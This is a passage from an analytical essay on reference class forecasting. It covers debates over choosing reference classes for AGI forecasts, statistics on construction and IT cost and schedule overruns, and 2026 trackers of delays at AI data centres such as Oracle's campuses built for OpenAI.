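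It is better to forecast the construction and the research separately. Suppose that, based on past construction projects, a company has a 70% chance of getting the computing power it needs by its deadline. Suppose also that, based on past research programmes, the research has a 30% chance of succeeding in time with that computing power, and no chance without it. The project's chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Even if the data centre were certain to open on time, the chance would rise only to 30%. A forecaster who put the whole project in the megaproject class would overlook the limit set by the research, and might treat a well-run construction site as strong evidence that the project will succeed.

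### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned about superhuman AI, attacked loose uses of reference classes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepts that the method works in the experiments. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and those without such plans expected to finish four days before, but both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days early but handed them in one day early, as they said they usually had in the past. Predicting the next essay is like drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn. The new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble each other, so it's reasonable to stop arguing and go with the record.

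Yudkowsky objects to people who cite those experiments as authority in cases that look nothing like them. His example is an argument about whether AI would begin improving itself and transform the world. The LessWrong user taw classed this idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with four earlier jumps in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and extrapolated to an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a reference class, he would pick the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that predictions of business as usual would look "pathetically overconservative".

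Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side picks a class that supports what it already believes. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it was just like the examples in their class. He preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions. He also suggested listing the past events as plain facts, without labels such as "outside view", and asking how much they imply about the new case.

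The six tests largely support his view of this example. Hanson had four cases and Yudkowsky had two, while taw's class mixes prophecies with technical forecasts and has no agreed list of members. These problems don't undermine a forecast of the data centre, which comes much closer to the barrel.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and was not trying to end the discussion. He regards inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. Outside views rely on surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views rely on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He cares how well grounded the concepts are, so he wanted to compare concepts, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving", by how reliable they were and how they had performed when others used them. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't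 usually try to end the discussion, but thought that he had in the post about growth.

This is a good answer to the charge of halting the argument, but only a partial answer to the charge of picking a convenient class. In the same thread, Hanson said that the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was the record of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't extrapolate the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advances. A forecaster can reduce the temptation to pick a convenient class by choosing one, and writing down the reasons, before looking up its success rate. This is difficult with famous cases because the forecaster already knows roughly how they turned out.

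### The term "outside view"

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, proposed that forecasters stop using the term because people applied it to too many different things. He listed these uses from memory of hundreds of conversations. They included reference classes, but also extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both this list and his list for "inside view". He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved reference classes.

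Kokotajlo's main worry was that all these practices borrowed the good reputation of reference class forecasting. Evidence that past completion times predict when an essay will be finished doesn't show that a hunch about science fiction is reliable. He opened with someone's claim that, because nobody has seen AGI take off, people can only study it with the outside view. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many earlier take-offs to learn from.

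He wanted people to name the method they were using, not to abandon any of the methods. He reserved "reference class" for large samples with close similarities, and used "analogy" for looser comparisons or smaller samples. By that standard, "state missions" in the table above is an analogy.

A later reviewer of the post agreed with much of the advice but thought a ban went too far. The reviewer preferred to ask speakers what they mean, since people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy" and nobody proposes to drop those. Another reader kept using both terms, "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that science backs either one. Kokotajlo called the moderate version "very sensible" but stood by his own. The disagreement is mostly about habits of speech. Anyone who hears that a project will probably fail "on the outside view"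 can ask which cases the speaker counted. If the speaker counted none, the phrase adds nothing to their opinion.

### Several classes at once

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, responds to Yudkowsky by treating a reference class as a starting point for discussion. He cites Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, and Dan Gardner, who found that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it. He also cites Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill. This supports starting with a base rate, but it is weaker support for any particular base rate for AGI, because Tetlock's tournaments mostly covered questions that had answers within about a year.

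A forecaster who can't defend any single reference class can use several. Davidson used four in his forecast for Open Philanthropy, deliberately including some that pointed to high probabilities and some that pointed to low ones. Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build gave a lower bound of 1% on the probability of AGI by 2036. Technologies that transformed work and society gave an upper bound of 9%, as did other exciting technologies that scientists are working towards. Famous mathematical conjectures gave 6%, but he considered them the least informative class. His central estimate was 4%, before he allowed for the rapid growth of AI research.

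Hájek and Hanson were among the reviewers, who suggested many other classes. The figures deliberately leave out everything Davidson knew about how good AI systems were in 2021, so they are now more useful as an example of the method than as a forecast.

Freitas-Groff tried the same approach on a different question, which is whether superhuman AI would cause human extinction. His estimates describe what might happen after someone builds AGI, so they say nothing about whether a project will manage to build it. But they show how far apart reasonable-looking classes can be. These are his average figures for the chance of extinction over 50 years:

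| Reference class | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% |
| Harmful incidents with AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% |

Different ways of interpreting and combining the reference classes gave estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, so the highest was more than a thousand times the lowest.

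Most of these classes fail at least one of the six tests. For example, a car recall is a very different outcome from human extinction. For the threatening inventions, he had to estimate the rate of something that has never happened, so he used a standard formula that gives 0.5 / (*n* + 1) after *n* inventions and no extinctions. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many inventions he counts as threatening. It is about 6% with seven inventions and 0.6% with 81.

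The class of more capable species has the same weakness. About half of all very large animal species died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the only member of the class, the rate is 50%. If the class includes all eight species of great ape, and the other seven caused no extinctions, the average is 50% / 8, or about 6%. With the same evidence about animals, the average falls to 0.1% if the class includes all 450 or so species of primate.

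Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and says that choosing and weighting the classes took a lot of judgment. He finds the tennis objection "informative but not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others and because the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. The more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried about AI they should be. Someone with a very low estimate is probably relying on asteroids and supernovas, and would have to explain why those are comparable to an AI system that can pursue goals.

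## Estimating delay and cost overrun from comparable projects

Once a forecaster has chosen a reference class, estimating delay or cost takes only a little arithmetic. Overrun records usually leave out cancelled projects, so the estimate applies to projects that get finished. The chance that a project never reaches its goal needs a separate estimate.

### From past overruns to an uplift

The data in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* are few enough to work through by hand. The team collected records of the 25 most recently completed government road projects that cost more than HK$100 million. It dropped those that began before 1993, when the government changed how it allowed for risk. Eighteen projects had usable cost estimates from the early stage at which the government accepted them in principle. These are their cost overruns in percent, from smallest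 to largest:

−52, −47, −37, −33, −32, −7, +1, +1, +14, +18, +29, +31, +32, +43, +47, +52, +62, +68

Suppose the sponsor of a new road will accept a 50% risk of going over budget. Nine of the 18 projects had overruns of 14% or less, so adding 14% to the estimate would have been enough for half of them. If the sponsor will accept only a 20% risk, the addition has to cover 80% of past projects. Adding 43% covers 14 of the 18 (78%) and adding 47% covers 15 (83%), so the required addition is about 45%. This added percentage is called the contingency uplift. For a certainty *p*, the uplift is the smallest overrun *x* such that at least a share *p* of past projects had an overrun of *x* or less. Forecasters call the 50% and 80% certainty levels P50 and P80.

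The team smoothed its curves, so its published figures differ slightly from the ones in the raw list. It also worked out uplifts for schedules and for later estimates:

| When the government made the estimate | Cost, P50 | Cost, P80 | Time, P50 | Time, P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project accepted in principle | +13% | +44% | +26% | +75% |
| Money set aside, design under way | +7% | +34% | +22% | +53% |
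| Budget approved, ready for tender | −1% | +14% | +8% | +26% |

Suppose the government has just accepted a road project in principle, with an estimate of $500 million and 60 months. At a 50% risk of overrun, the budget becomes 500 × 1.13, or $565 million, and the schedule becomes 60 × 1.26, or about 76 months. At a 20% risk, they become $720 million and 105 months. If the estimate were still the same when the project was ready for tender, the 20% figures would be only $570 million and 76 months.

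The 60 months run from the date of the estimate, not from the start of construction, which in Hong Kong generally came more than halfway through a project. The $500 million must be in constant prices and exclude any allowance for risk. The past estimates had no such allowance, so adding 44% to a figure that already includes a contingency would count the same risk twice.

A sponsor who chooses P80 for both cost and time has between a 60% and an 80% chance of meeting both. The chance is 80% if every project that overruns on one also overruns on the other, and 60% if no project overruns on both.

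Uplifts vary a lot from one class to another. Flyvbjerg's curve for rail projects, in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives an uplift of about 40% at a 50% risk of overrun (P50), so a railway estimated at $500 million would need a budget of $700 million to have even odds of staying within it. The gap between P50 and P80 also varies. A forecast for Switzerland's planned nuclear waste store put the cost uplift at 67% for P50 and 202% for P80, and the schedule uplift at 40% and 104%. The sponsor of such an unusual project has to decide how much risk to accept before a budget figure is meaningful.

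A larger uplift also has a drawback, since managers who have a contingency tend to spend it. The Hong Kong team found no strong evidence of this in its sample, where half the projects underspent their early budgets. It still suggested splitting the contingency, with perhaps 10% held by the contract manager, another 10% by the project manager and a further 20% centrally by the agency.

### Averages by type of project

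The newest figures from Flyvbjerg's group come from Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, who compare costs across 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They measure overrun in constant prices from the final investment decision. The table gives 14 of the types:

| Type of project | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
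|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 17% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
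| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Average cost overruns change as more projects are added to the data. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) reported averages of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, from 258 transport projects in 20 countries. The rail and road averages have since fallen by five or six percentage points, so small differences between project types aren't worth arguing over.

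The ranking looks more reliable. A separate team of US researchers examined 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024 and also found that nuclear power was the riskiest investment and solar the least risky, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

The Olympics are the only project type in which every project went over budget. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) found an average overrun of 159% in real terms across the 23 Games since 1960 with available cost figures. Paris 2024 stood at 115%, even though the organisers had promised frugal Games and planned to reuse existing venues. Montreal 1976 had the largest overrun, at 720%, and leaving it out would lower the average to 134%. The median is 118%.

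### Fat tails

The average overrun is an even worse guide for IT projects. In an early sample of 1,471 of them, the average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. Those projects alone add 200 / 6, or about 33 points, to the average, so the other five in six must have averaged (27 − 33.3) / (5/6), or about 8% under budget. Adding 27% to every budget would have given most projects money they didn't need and left one in six far short.

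Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, found a similar pattern in 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project finished on budget and 24% late. But 18% went more than 25% over budget, and the typical project in that group cost 130% more than planned and took 41% longer. Projects that their own staff described as unique were three times as likely to be in that group.

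Projects in such data can underrun because their budgets were cut. Over the preceding four years, half of all the public-sector projects had lost an average of 75% of their budgets this way. A project that spends a quarter of its original budget has probably delivered much less than its sponsors first wanted.

The fullest study of the tail is *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022). It covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, 4,677 of which have both an estimated and an actual cost. The median project cost exactly what its sponsors had planned, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. The most extreme case was a small customisation job with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. That one job adds 280 / 4,677, or six percentage points, to the sample's average overrun.

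About 11% of the projects more than doubled their budgets. Among these, the overruns roughly follow a power law. The share that cost more than *x* times the budget is about

(*x* / 2)^−1.3.

Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1.3, 41% of the projects that pass twice their budget also pass four times (2^−1.3), and 5% pass twenty times (10^−1.3). The chance of a further doubling stays the same however large the overrun already is, so a project that has reached four times its budget still has a 41% chance of reaching eight, whereas under a bell curve each doubling would be much less likely than the one before. Above ten times the budget, the actual overruns were even more extreme than the power law predicts.

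The size of the exponent, here 1.3, determines which statistics make sense. If it is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and the standard deviation from any sample is a poor guide to the risk. If it is 1 or less, the average is infinite too. In a sample from such a distribution the average never settles down, because sooner or later a new case arrives that is large enough to shift it. (The paper gives the exponent as 2.3, because it describes a related curve, the probability density, whose exponent is always one higher.)

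Later papers put IT past the second threshold, where the theoretical average overrun is infinite. The abstract of *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* reports that IT is the only one of 23 project types with an exponent of 1 or less. The difference from 1.3 may come more from the method than from the projects. In the 2022 study, the exponent depended on where the tail was taken to begin, and it fell below 1 when that point was between about 7 and 19 times the budget. No real project can cost an infinite amount, since its sponsor would run out of money first. In practice, a forecaster shouldn't trust an average overrun for IT to within even tens of percentage points.

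The same caution applies to the 2026 paper's main claim, that "modular natives" face a fundamentally different kind of risk from other projects. The paper uses this term for solar power, wind power, transmission lines and pipelines, because builders assemble them from many copies of a standard unit. Their average overrun was 12%, against 54% for the other 19 types, and their exponent was 2.63, against 0.97.

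Repetition plausibly makes costs more predictable, but the test is weak. The four types are also the four with the smallest average overruns in the table, and they were chosen without an independent measure of modularity. IT makes up just over half of the projects in the other group, so it could account for most of that group's very fat tail.

The 2022 study suggests that one project in nine or so goes so badly wrong because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so one faulty part can force changes in many others. The study tested this idea by simulating a system of 300 components, of which about half had no dependants, one had 75 and another had 25. In each of 5,000 runs, a randomly chosen component overran by a random amount, and the overrun spread to everything that depended on it. The total costs roughly followed a power law. This makes the mechanism believable, but the dependencies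 were chosen for the simulation and the first overrun could be as large as 280 times a component's cost, so the result doesn't show that real overruns arise this way.

Delays had a thinner tail than cost overruns. For the 962 IT projects with schedule data, the exponent was 2.3, high enough for both the average and the variance to be finite. A forecaster can therefore be somewhat more confident about dates than about costs, at least for IT.

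The choice between the average and the median overrun depends on how many projects are being budgeted. The Hong Kong team recommends the median (P50) for an agency with many projects, because savings on some will offset overruns on others. That works for its roads, where the average overrun (11%) is close to the P50 uplift (13%). It would be a bad mistake for IT, where the P50 uplift is zero but the average overrun is 80%. An agency that budgeted for 100 equally large IT projects at P50 should expect to spend about 80% more than planned. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) recommends the average for portfolios.

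The sponsor of a single project is better off budgeting for a high percentile of past overruns, but also needs to know how large the overruns above it are. According to *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate* (2024), almost one in five digitalisation projects go at least 50% over budget, and those overrun by 447% on average. A sponsor who adds 50% to an IT budget will therefore have enough about four times in five. In the remaining cases, the project will need, on average, roughly another 400% of the original estimate. Most sponsors would then have to consider giving up, so it helps to decide in advance how much to spend before doing so.

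### Projects with unproven technology

Roads and office software mostly rely on methods that already work. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND Corporation study, covers industrial projects that were closer to research than those. It uses confidential data on 44 plants that 34 chemical, oil and mineral companies had built in North America over the previous fifteen years. Most of the plants used some new technology, and a few standard plants served as comparisons.

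Three things explained most of the variation in how far costs exceeded estimates: how much the technology departed from that of earlier plants, how well the company had defined the site and related details before estimating, and how complex the plant was. Inflation, new regulations, changes in scope, bad weather and strikes were not main causes, though many people in the industry blamed them.

More than half of the plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. New technology was again a main reason, along with whether the plant had to handle solid materials. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, concluded that innovative plants typically need four or five years to fix basic performance problems. A forecaster who measures delay only up to opening day would miss most of that time.

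Merrow and his co-authors point out that planners can judge how new a project's technology is, how well the project is defined and how complex it is long before they spend much money. If a project is more novel or less well defined than most in its reference class, its uplift should come from higher up the distribution. This adjustment goes against the sponsor's interest, so it is less likely to bring back the optimism the method is meant to remove.

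The RAND model doesn't transfer easily to other fields, though. Hess, Merrow and Pei (1987) applied it to a first-of-a-kind power station in *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology* and found the results reasonable, but they wanted data from four to six carefully chosen power plants before relying on it for that field. AI research is much less like chemical plants than power stations are, so the model is probably even harder to transfer to AI projects.

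The RAND data also show that research is much less predictable than construction. Research and development took 25 months on average and construction took 24, but the longest research stage took 170 months, nearly seven times the average, while the longest construction stage took 53, a little over twice the average. Some of the spread is due to differences in the plants' size and complexity, and the figures are durations rather than overruns, but the averages alone would still have made the two stages look equally easy to schedule.

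Large scientific projects and space missions combine the two kinds of work. Aerospace projects in the 2026 dataset cost 60% more than planned on average, somewhat less than IT projects, but 42% of them went more than 50% over budget, compared with 18% for IT. Large overruns are therefore common in aerospace, while an IT project will probably avoid one but has a small chance of a disastrous overrun. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

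OpenAI's 29-month schedule for an automated researcher would end in October 2028 if it ran 24% late, like the typical public-sector IT project, and in March 2029 if it ran 41% late, like the typical one that goes badly. Both dates assume that the project succeeds. IT projects are also a poor match, because programmers on most of them know that what they are building is possible. Given the 170-month research stage, the range should be far wider than these five months.

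### Testing the forecasts

The Hong Kong team tested its uplifts by leaving out one project at a time, calculating the uplift from the other 17, and checking whether it would have covered the missing project's overrun. The P50 uplift was enough for nine of the 18 projects and the P80 uplift for 14, or 78%. The team took this as confirmation that the reference class is robust.

Any list of 18 different numbers would give nine at P50 in this test. If the missing project is one of the nine cheapest relative to its estimate, the median of the other 17 is the tenth-lowest number in the original list, which is higher than the missing one. If it is one of the nine most expensive, the median is the ninth-lowest, which is lower than the missing one. For similar reasons, the P80 result can hardly vary. The test therefore confirms that the team did its sums correctly, but it can't show whether the next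 road will resemble the last 18.

A better test compares the method with other methods on real projects. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that a dozen independent evaluations supported reference class forecasting, and listed eight of them. They quote one, by Batselier and Vanhoucke, which used data from real construction projects and concluded that the method "performs best, for both cost and time forecasting". This is the most useful kind of evidence for forecasting a building project, but someone forecasting a research programme has to extrapolate from it.

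Experience in government is encouraging but harder to interpret. According to the Hong Kong paper, projects at Britain's transport ministry that used the method had smaller overruns than those that didn't. Part of that improvement is automatic. If a road will cost $144 million regardless, raising its budget from $100 million to $144 million eliminates a 44% overrun without saving any money. The ministry also cancelled some projects after seeing the corrected estimates, which is arguably a larger benefit. In 2012, an official there said that the uplifts had become too high compared with actual costs. If planners start making more honest estimates, uplifts based on older projects will be too large until someone updates the data.

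Edinburgh's tram line is another hard case. Its planners first used a P80 forecast, and costs then exceeded it. Critics count this against the method. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reply that a P80 forecast should fail one time in five, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimates. The first reply is correct, but it also means that no single success is evidence for the method. Out of 20 projects with P80 budgets, about four should go over, and ten overruns would be strong evidence that the uplifts were too small.

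### The dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui

The tram was one item in a broad 2018 attack by the construction researcher Peter Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who called the findings of Flyvbjerg's group myths and "fake news". The group replied by accusing them of "statistical ineptitude". Three of the disagreements between the two sides matter to a forecaster.

Researchers disagree about which budget to measure cost overrun from. Flyvbjerg's group uses the budget at the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui think this exaggerates the problem and prefer the budget at the signing of the contract. The reply is that the right baseline depends on the question. Overrun from the contract budget shows how well a contractor performed, while overrun from the earlier budget shows whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost.

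For the Hong Kong roads, the average overrun was 11% when measured from acceptance in principle, but −1% when measured from the point at which projects were ready for tender. A forecaster should use the figure that matches the stage of the new project's estimate. A completion date that a company announces before it has designed anything is an early-stage estimate, where uplifts are largest.

The second disagreement is about whether the original 258 transport projects were a representative sample. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say they were not, and calculate that 383 were needed. The group correctly replies that the size of the population hardly matters, just as a poll of Iceland needs about as many respondents as a poll of the United States. But a larger sample wouldn't remove bias, and the group had already accepted that its sample was unrepresentative. It argues that the bias makes overruns look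 too small, since organisations that keep good records and share them probably also manage projects better.

Companies with embarrassing records seem likely to be underrepresented, since they had good reason not to share their data. In the IT study, only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to share theirs. But the wider dataset also draws on auditors' reports, and auditors may take more interest in projects that have gone wrong. Nobody can measure the overall bias, because the missing projects have no usable records.

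The critics also cite the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which reported that most transport projects there finish close to their announced costs. In its main dataset of 542 projects, only 34% went over budget, compared with 86% in Flyvbjerg's. According to the reply, the institute removed 56 projects with very large overruns and assumed no early overrun wherever early costs were missing. Both choices lower the share over budget. Among the 51 projects whose data the institute's staff collected by hand, 65% went over budget, and by more on average than in Flyvbjerg's data. An earlier study by Love himself found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects. It seems safe to say that most large transport projects go over budget, but less safe to say that nearly nine in ten do everywhere.

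The third disagreement is about causes. Flyvbjerg's group agrees with Love that changes in scope and complexity matter, but argues that bias is the root cause because planners know such changes happen and keep underestimating them. Its main evidence is that transport estimates miss in the same direction far more often than chance would allow. If the errors were honest mistakes, estimates should be too high about as often as too low.

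This argument is strong for transport, but in the group's own IT data, overruns and underruns are about equally common, and the overruns tend to be larger. Problems spreading between connected parts would explain that difference at least as well as optimism does. The RAND results also suggest that both sides are partly right. Love would have expected changes in scope to be a main cause of cost growth in those plants, and they were not, but new technology and complexity did explain which plants overran most. Bias could still explain why the estimates for advanced plants were generally too low.

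Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also want the data to be public so that others can check the results. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors agree in principle but say that project owners often insist on non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate most of the averages in the table of project types.

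## Delay and overrun in AI data centres and training runs

Past construction projects should predict delay and overrun at the gigawatt data centre better than either OpenAI project does. Newer evidence comes from several firms that counted late data centres in 2026. The share they found in trouble ranged from under 5% to more than 90%, mostly because they counted different projects.

### What the trackers counted

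Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, produced the most quoted estimate of data centre delays in February 2026. According to Latitude Media (2026), Sightline tracked 777 data centres larger than 50 megawatts announced since January 2024. Developers planned to open 140 of them in 2026, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, and Sightline expected 30% to 50% to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) adds that the late sites would open in 2027 at the earliest, and that some might never open.

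Of the 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late. Semafor reports that another 10% quietly revised their opening dates. If the two groups don't overlap, 36% missed their original date, and a tracker that used only each project's latest date would have overlooked more than a quarter of those delays.

Sightline's range for 2026 is hard to reconcile with its own construction data. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts showed no sign of construction in February, and that a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Sites that hadn't started by then would normally miss December, so up to about 69% of the capacity should have been late. Perhaps the unstarted sites were unusually large, so that the share of projects running late was smaller than the share of capacity, or perhaps Sightline missed sites already under construction.

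In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported an estimate from another firm, Currence, which also tracked 777 projects and also expected 30% to 50% of 16 gigawatts to be late. The figures match too closely to count as independent confirmation.

Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) reports that SynMax, an analytics firm, expected about 40% of US sites due in 2026 to be more than three months late. SynMax looked for cleared land and foundations in satellite images, then checked the images against permits, public statements and interviews. One site it expected to be late was a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is building for OpenAI. The campus was publicly due in the second half of 2026, but in early April only one of six cleared plots showed any building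 work. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but considered 2027 more realistic.

OpenAI replied that its build-out was "on schedule", and Oracle said the same of each site it was developing for OpenAI. Both companies may be working to internal schedules that differ from the public dates, in which case they and SynMax could all be right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres from satellite images and permits, projected that Shackelford's first chips would be running in January 2027, which fits SynMax's estimate.

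In October the *Financial Times* reported on 47 large projects, using data from a firm called RegLayer. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, says the 47 had "fallen through". The Yeshiva World's *AI BUILDOUT STUMBLES* (2026), apparently describing the same 47, says "delayed or canceled". Only "fallen through" would justify lowering the chance that a project ever opens.

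RegLayer's count of 47 also comes without a total. It would be 34% of the 140 projects that Sightline expected in 2026, or 6% of Sightline's 777, but RegLayer used its own list. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations by February. Some of the difference is probably a real increase, since *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) put the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. But *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) gives a similar $68 billion for the second quarter, and that figure covers 45 projects that local opposition had either blocked or only delayed.

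### The dispute over the denominator

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that Sightline's sample contains too many projects that were never going to open on time. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data centre forecasts, so they have a commercial interest in showing that free forecasts are wrong.

SemiAnalysis's examples are still persuasive. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a possible 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for developers and customers. A tracker that accepts the announcement records a late data centre, but SemiAnalysis never expected a data centre there. Announcing a site costs little, and by April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new connections, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis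 also says that the two largest cloud companies had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, which was Sightline's figure for all companies combined.

SemiAnalysis's own headline numbers are weaker evidence. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that big cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 moved by about 1%, and its forecast for leased sites moved by less than 5%. These percentages measure how much SemiAnalysis revised its forecasts. It had already replaced many of the developers' dates with later ones, so its forecasts could be stable even if every developer were late.

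Suppose that 40 of the 140 projects are speculative and all of them miss their dates, while 15 of the 100 solid projects do. Then 55 of the 140 projects, or 39%, are late, which is in the middle of Sightline's range. The rate among the solid projects is 15%. Both are correct base rates. A lender who knows only that a developer has issued a press release should start near 39%, and one who has seen a signed power contract should start lower.

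GlobalData's analysts reported an even less favourable count in MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). Of 583 projects announced in 2025, 526 hadn't started construction, and GlobalData rated only 31 of those highly likely to start. But AI data centres take two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so a project announced in 2025 could be on time even if construction hadn't started by June 2026.

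| Who counted | Which projects | What counted as trouble | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 110 due in 2025 | Opened late | 26% |
| Sightline | 140 due in 2026 | Expected to open in 2027 or later | 30–50% |
| SynMax | US sites due in 2026 | Expected to be over three months late | About 40% |
| GlobalData | 526 announced in 2025 and not yet started | Not rated highly likely to start | 94% |
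| RegLayer | Large projects, total unknown | Fallen through, or perhaps delayed | 47 projects |
| SemiAnalysis | Capacity it already expected by the end of 2026 | Change in its own forecast over six months | 1% to under 5% |

The first row is the best starting point because only it compares final outcomes with the dates developers gave, although it covers a single year and includes sites as small as 50 megawatts.

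SemiAnalysis has a reasonable rule for moving a project to a narrower reference class, which is that it leaves the riskiest stage when it has at least two, and preferably three, of land, a defined source of power, and permits. Serious projects still run late after that. In March 2025 DataOne, a developer with no earlier US data centre, promised the cloud company Nebius the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site in four months. Suppliers delivered late, and fitting the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer than putting up the shell. SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 megawatts took 10 or 11 months, an overrun of 150% to 175%. The firm points out that this was still very fast for the industry, so the overrun was mainly due to an unrealistic schedule.

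### How long a gigawatt takes

A forecaster who distrusts announced dates can instead use the time comparable sites took. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power at between 1 and 3.6 years, measured from the first visible land clearing or building work to the earliest date on which the whole site can draw a gigawatt.

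The end dates were projections, though most of the starting dates were observed. When Epoch AI published the range in November 2025, it expected five sites to cross a gigawatt during 2026. The one-year figure was xAI's own plan for its Colossus 2 site. The range therefore partly reflects developers' schedules, which a forecaster was trying to avoid relying on.

Later data suggest that some of these dates were early. Epoch AI had expected OpenAI's Abilene campus in Texas to reach a gigawatt in July 2026. In mid-2026, it estimated that the site had the computing power of about 510,000 Nvidia H100 chips in late May, and projected a million for 1 November. If electrical power rises in proportion to computing power, a 1.2-gigawatt campus would have been at roughly 0.6 gigawatts in May and would reach one gigawatt in the autumn, a few months late. The method is imprecise, because Epoch AI infers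 electrical power from cooling equipment, whose true capacity can be half or twice the estimate.

Epoch AI's sample is biased in the opposite direction from Sightline's. It began with 13 of the largest US sites, most of them backed by rich companies and already visible from space, so it includes few projects that were abandoned before construction. It is therefore a good reference class for a campus under construction but a poor one for a campus that has only been announced.

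### A forecast for Oracle's New Mexico campus

Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is harder to classify. Oracle (2025) announced it with OpenAI in September 2025 as one of three new sites. The plan is for four buildings and about 2.45 gigawatts, and the developers have discussed spending up to $165 billion.

The public schedule for the New Mexico data centre campus had construction starting in late 2025 and operations starting in late 2026. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. By September the target was 2028, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). Oracle issued the notice, which invokes a contract clause that excuses a party when events outside its control intervene, to delay payments if the campus opened late. Oracle still said that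 the project "remains on our planned schedule", and a forecaster who measured delay against the latest schedule would record none.

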